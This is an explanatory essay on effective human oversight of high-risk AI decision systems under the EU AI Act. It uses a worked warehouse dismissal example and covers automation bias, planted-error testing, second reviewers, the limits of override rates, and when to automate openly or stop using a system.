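Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, deployers must also monitor the system and, if a risk arises, suspend its use and inform those concerned. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

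None of these duties applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* and *Article 26* give start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as dismissal, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety laws. The duties may never apply to software as simple as what Marta's employer uses now, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that member states can give workers more protection than the Act does.

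The AI Act's rule on automation bias seems unlikely to achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses too much on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A developer could put a warning about automation bias on the manager's screen, but it is the employer who gives him twenty minutes for forty names. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

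### When oversight is effective

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without defining it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition that they hope courts will find useful. They start from the aim of reducing risk, and say that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things:

- *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result. Someone working with a factory robot may need a stop button, while a university admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation. A stop button that doesn't work gives her no causal power.
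- *Epistemic access* is knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it.
- *Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. An overseer can lose it through lack of sleep, or because the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions* means that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who overrides high rankings for applicants of colour may have the other three, but isn't an effective overseer.

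Sterz and colleagues consider the first three sufficient for moral responsibility, so on their account it is fair to hold an effective overseer responsible for harm she fails to prevent. Marta's manager had causal power, since he could have refused, but he had no epistemic access to the faulty scanner. His intentions may not have been fitting either if the company also rated him on how fast his pickers worked. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must choose the best applicants and also make sure the selection is fair.

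Their definition also reveals a gap in Article 14, which requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input. Marta's score was calculated correctly from false records. A lawyer could argue that a faulty scanner is one of the malfunctions an overseer must be able to notice. But a developer could follow the list closely and still build an excellent display of the score that gives overseers no way to check the data behind it.

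How much an overseer needs to know and control also depends on the purpose of the oversight. Faas and colleagues, who ran the drone experiment, think knowledge and control matter more for preventing ethical harm than for improving performance.

Meeting the four conditions enables an overseer to catch errors, but doesn't guarantee that she will. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The four conditions are more useful for designing a review process, while Gaube and colleagues' standard is more useful for finding out whether the process works.

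### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven consider the broader question of whether people control the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules. In 2018 they proposed two conditions for *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons.

The *tracking* condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. One way to test this is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether the outcome changes. The warehouse wants to dismiss slow workers, but it would have dismissed Marta whether she picked 91 items an hour with a working scanner or 104 with a broken one, so the arrangement fails the test.

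The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The operations director is the best candidate because she chose the threshold. But if she never considered how a faulty scanner would affect the scores, she didn't understand the system well enough to meet the condition.

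Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. If the warehouse tested its scanners every day and its director understood the consequences of the rule, it might come closer to meaningful control without the Friday review than it does now with it. However, people may disagree about which reasons the system should track. The company may think only speed matters, while Marta may think her ten years of reliable work should count too.

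### Measures that help reviewers catch errors

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the system's recommendation worked best in Green and Chen's experiments. This probably works because it reduces *anchoring*, the tendency for a number that people see first to pull their judgement towards it. Sterz and colleagues explain that an anchor also makes people notice the facts that fit it. They cite research in which making people think about a case for a while before deciding reduced the effect, although people also liked the system less. But a manager who sees only three weeks at 91 items an hour will probably reach the wrong answer even before he sees a recommendation, so he also needs evidence from outside the system.

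A deployer can find out how many errors its reviewers miss by *planting* some, or adding cases with known mistakes to the normal workload. Without planted errors, the deployer usually learns of a missed error only if the affected person complains. Suppose the warehouse plants 40 wrong recommendations over several months and the manager catches 24. His detection rate is 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. The warehouse should also include cases where the recommendation is known to be right, because a manager who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The errors have to be realistic, since anyone would question a score of 9. The software must not send letters to the people in the planted cases.

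Planted errors may also give overseers useful practice. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who encounter a system's errors in training get better at spotting them later. Because that research concerned training, it is only indirect evidence for planting errors in everyday work.

Evidence that time pressure makes people rely on software supports a *cap on caseload*, but it doesn't show how high the cap should be. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI marked badly. A deployer could set its cap by increasing the time per case until reviewers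 stop catching more of the planted errors.

Reviewers can also save time if the system decides the clear cases and sends them the uncertain ones. In *conformal prediction*, the system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains only "retrain", the system goes ahead. If it contains "retrain" and "dismiss", a person chooses between them. Sterz and colleagues cite research showing that for some tasks, people choose more accurately from such a set than from all possible answers.

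However, the 95% is an average, and it depends on new cases resembling the ones used to set up the method. Marta's three steady weeks at 91 might have looked like a clear case and gone unreviewed, so reviewers need to see a random sample of the clear cases too.

A *second reviewer* helps most when the two reviewers work independently. If each catches 60% of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But if either can block a recommendation, and each wrongly blocks 2% of the correct ones, together they wrongly block nearly 4%.

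Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, border control, migration and asylum. But having two reviewers can weaken each one's sense of responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their oversight template to a hiring system with two overseers. One remedy is to hide the first reviewer's conclusion from the second and make one of them responsible for the final decision.

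If a reviewer can only reject outputs one at a time, the same fault will keep coming back, so someone needs the *authority to suspend the system*. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report about one patient. The clinical lead then suspends the AI for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. People should be able to suspend only part of a system, because a manager who has to shut down a whole warehouse to stop one faulty scanner will probably hesitate.

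Finally, *records* should show who made each decision and why. Sterz and colleagues think that having to explain a decision could make overseers more careful. But they warn that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if she can't explain her doubts well. The deployer can reduce this risk by requiring a reason for approvals too. The record should also include what the overseer saw, her first judgement, and who set the threshold, so that investigators can look beyond the person who made the final decision.

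### Why the override rate isn't enough

Counting how often reviewers override a system is much easier than finding out whether they were right. According to Green, guidance from European and British regulators suggests that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. But the rate of agreement can't show whether reviewers are doing a good job, even if a manager who has approved 4,000 names in a row does look suspicious.

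Suppose again that a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Three teams of reviewers each override 340 outputs, a rate of 3.4%:

| Team | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 | 0 | 160 |
| B | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| C | 0 | 340 | 840 |

Team A removes most of the errors, while Team C adds hundreds and removes none. A deployer that knew only the override rate couldn't tell them apart.

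A target for overrides would make the rate even less informative, because a manager who had to refuse 5% of recommendations could pick two of his forty names at random. A falling rate could mean either that the reviewers have become careless or that the system has improved. To find out which, the deployer can plant errors and have someone with better evidence re-examine a random sample of both approvals and overrides.

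A high override rate may also be a reason to change the system. Green argues that if policymakers don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

### Redesigning the Friday list

The easiest way to prevent Marta's dismissal is to check the scanners. In the redesigned process, an analyst compares each scanner's records with the stock counts every week, before the software calculates any scores. Suppose this clears five of the forty names.

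For each of the other 35, a supervisor describes the picker's work without seeing the score. A manager from another department reads this description and the stock counts, writes down what he would do, and only then sees the software's recommendation. He handles at most eight files a day, and five of the files he gets each week are planted cases. He then talks to each picker he is thinking of dismissing. If he still wants to dismiss someone, a second reviewer examines the case without knowing his conclusion. Both can freeze all dismissals that depend on a suspect scanner.

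| Step | Cases a week | Staff time per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check scanners against stock counts | – | – | 2 hours |
| Supervisor describes the picker's work | 35 | 10 minutes | 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Manager judges the file, then sees the recommendation | 40, including 5 planted | 15 minutes | 10 hours |
| Manager and picker talk for 20 minutes | 20 | 40 minutes for the two of them | 13 hours 20 minutes |
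| Second reviewer examines proposed dismissals | 15 | 20 minutes | 5 hours |
| Prepare planted cases, check records and look for patterns | – | – | 3 hours |
| **Total** | | | **39 hours 10 minutes** |

The old review took 20 minutes, so the new one adds nearly 39 hours a week, about one full-time job. At $50 an hour, that costs roughly $1,940 a week. These figures are invented, and a real warehouse would have to measure its own. If the new review prevented five wrongful dismissals a week, preventing each one would take just under eight hours of extra staff time, which may well be less than it takes to recruit and train a replacement.

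Marta would now have several chances to keep her job. The analyst might find the faulty scanner. If not, her supervisor might describe a fast worker, which wouldn't fit a score of 91, or Marta could mention the scanner herself. The planted cases test whether the manager reads the files, and his failure to do so was the first thing to go wrong that Friday afternoon. They can't test the conversations, because he can't interview an invented picker.

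The company could lower the threshold so that only ten pickers made the list each week. Most of the steps would then take about a quarter of the time. It could also offer retraining first, so that fewer pickers faced possible dismissal.

### When to automate openly, and when not to use the system

Some decisions don't justify this much work. Suppose the warehouse uses software to calculate overtime pay. The rule is clear, and each worker can compare her payslip with her own record of hours. If the software underpays her, the company can pay the difference the following week. A manager who approved every payslip would add little, and Green warns that too much human involvement can make such decisions worse.

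Openly automating a decision is reasonable when all of these are true:

- The decision applies a settled rule and needs little discretion.
- Tests show that the system is accurate, including for different groups of people.
- The affected person knows that software decided, and can see and check the facts it used.
- The deployer can reverse a mistake before it does serious harm.
- Appeals are free and quick, and go to someone with independent evidence and the power to change the result.
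- Somebody checks a random sample of the decisions that nobody appeals, and a named person answers for the system.

The law must also allow it. A deployer that meets these conditions can spend the time it saves on appeals and sampling, and doesn't have to pretend that a person considered every case.

Marta's dismissal doesn't meet them. It calls for discretion, since a good worker can have a bad month, and she could miss her rent before the company corrected a mistake. If the warehouse can't spare 39 hours a week, dismissing people automatically would be more honest than the present review, but no fairer. The company should stop using the software to recommend dismissals. It could still use the scores to decide which scanners to test or which pickers to offer training.

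A deployer should also stop using a system if nobody can check its data against independent evidence, or if reviewers keep missing planted errors even when given more time and training. Some uses would be wrong even with perfect oversight. If a government shouldn't be tracking peaceful protesters at all, a reviewer who corrects every false match only helps it track them more accurately.
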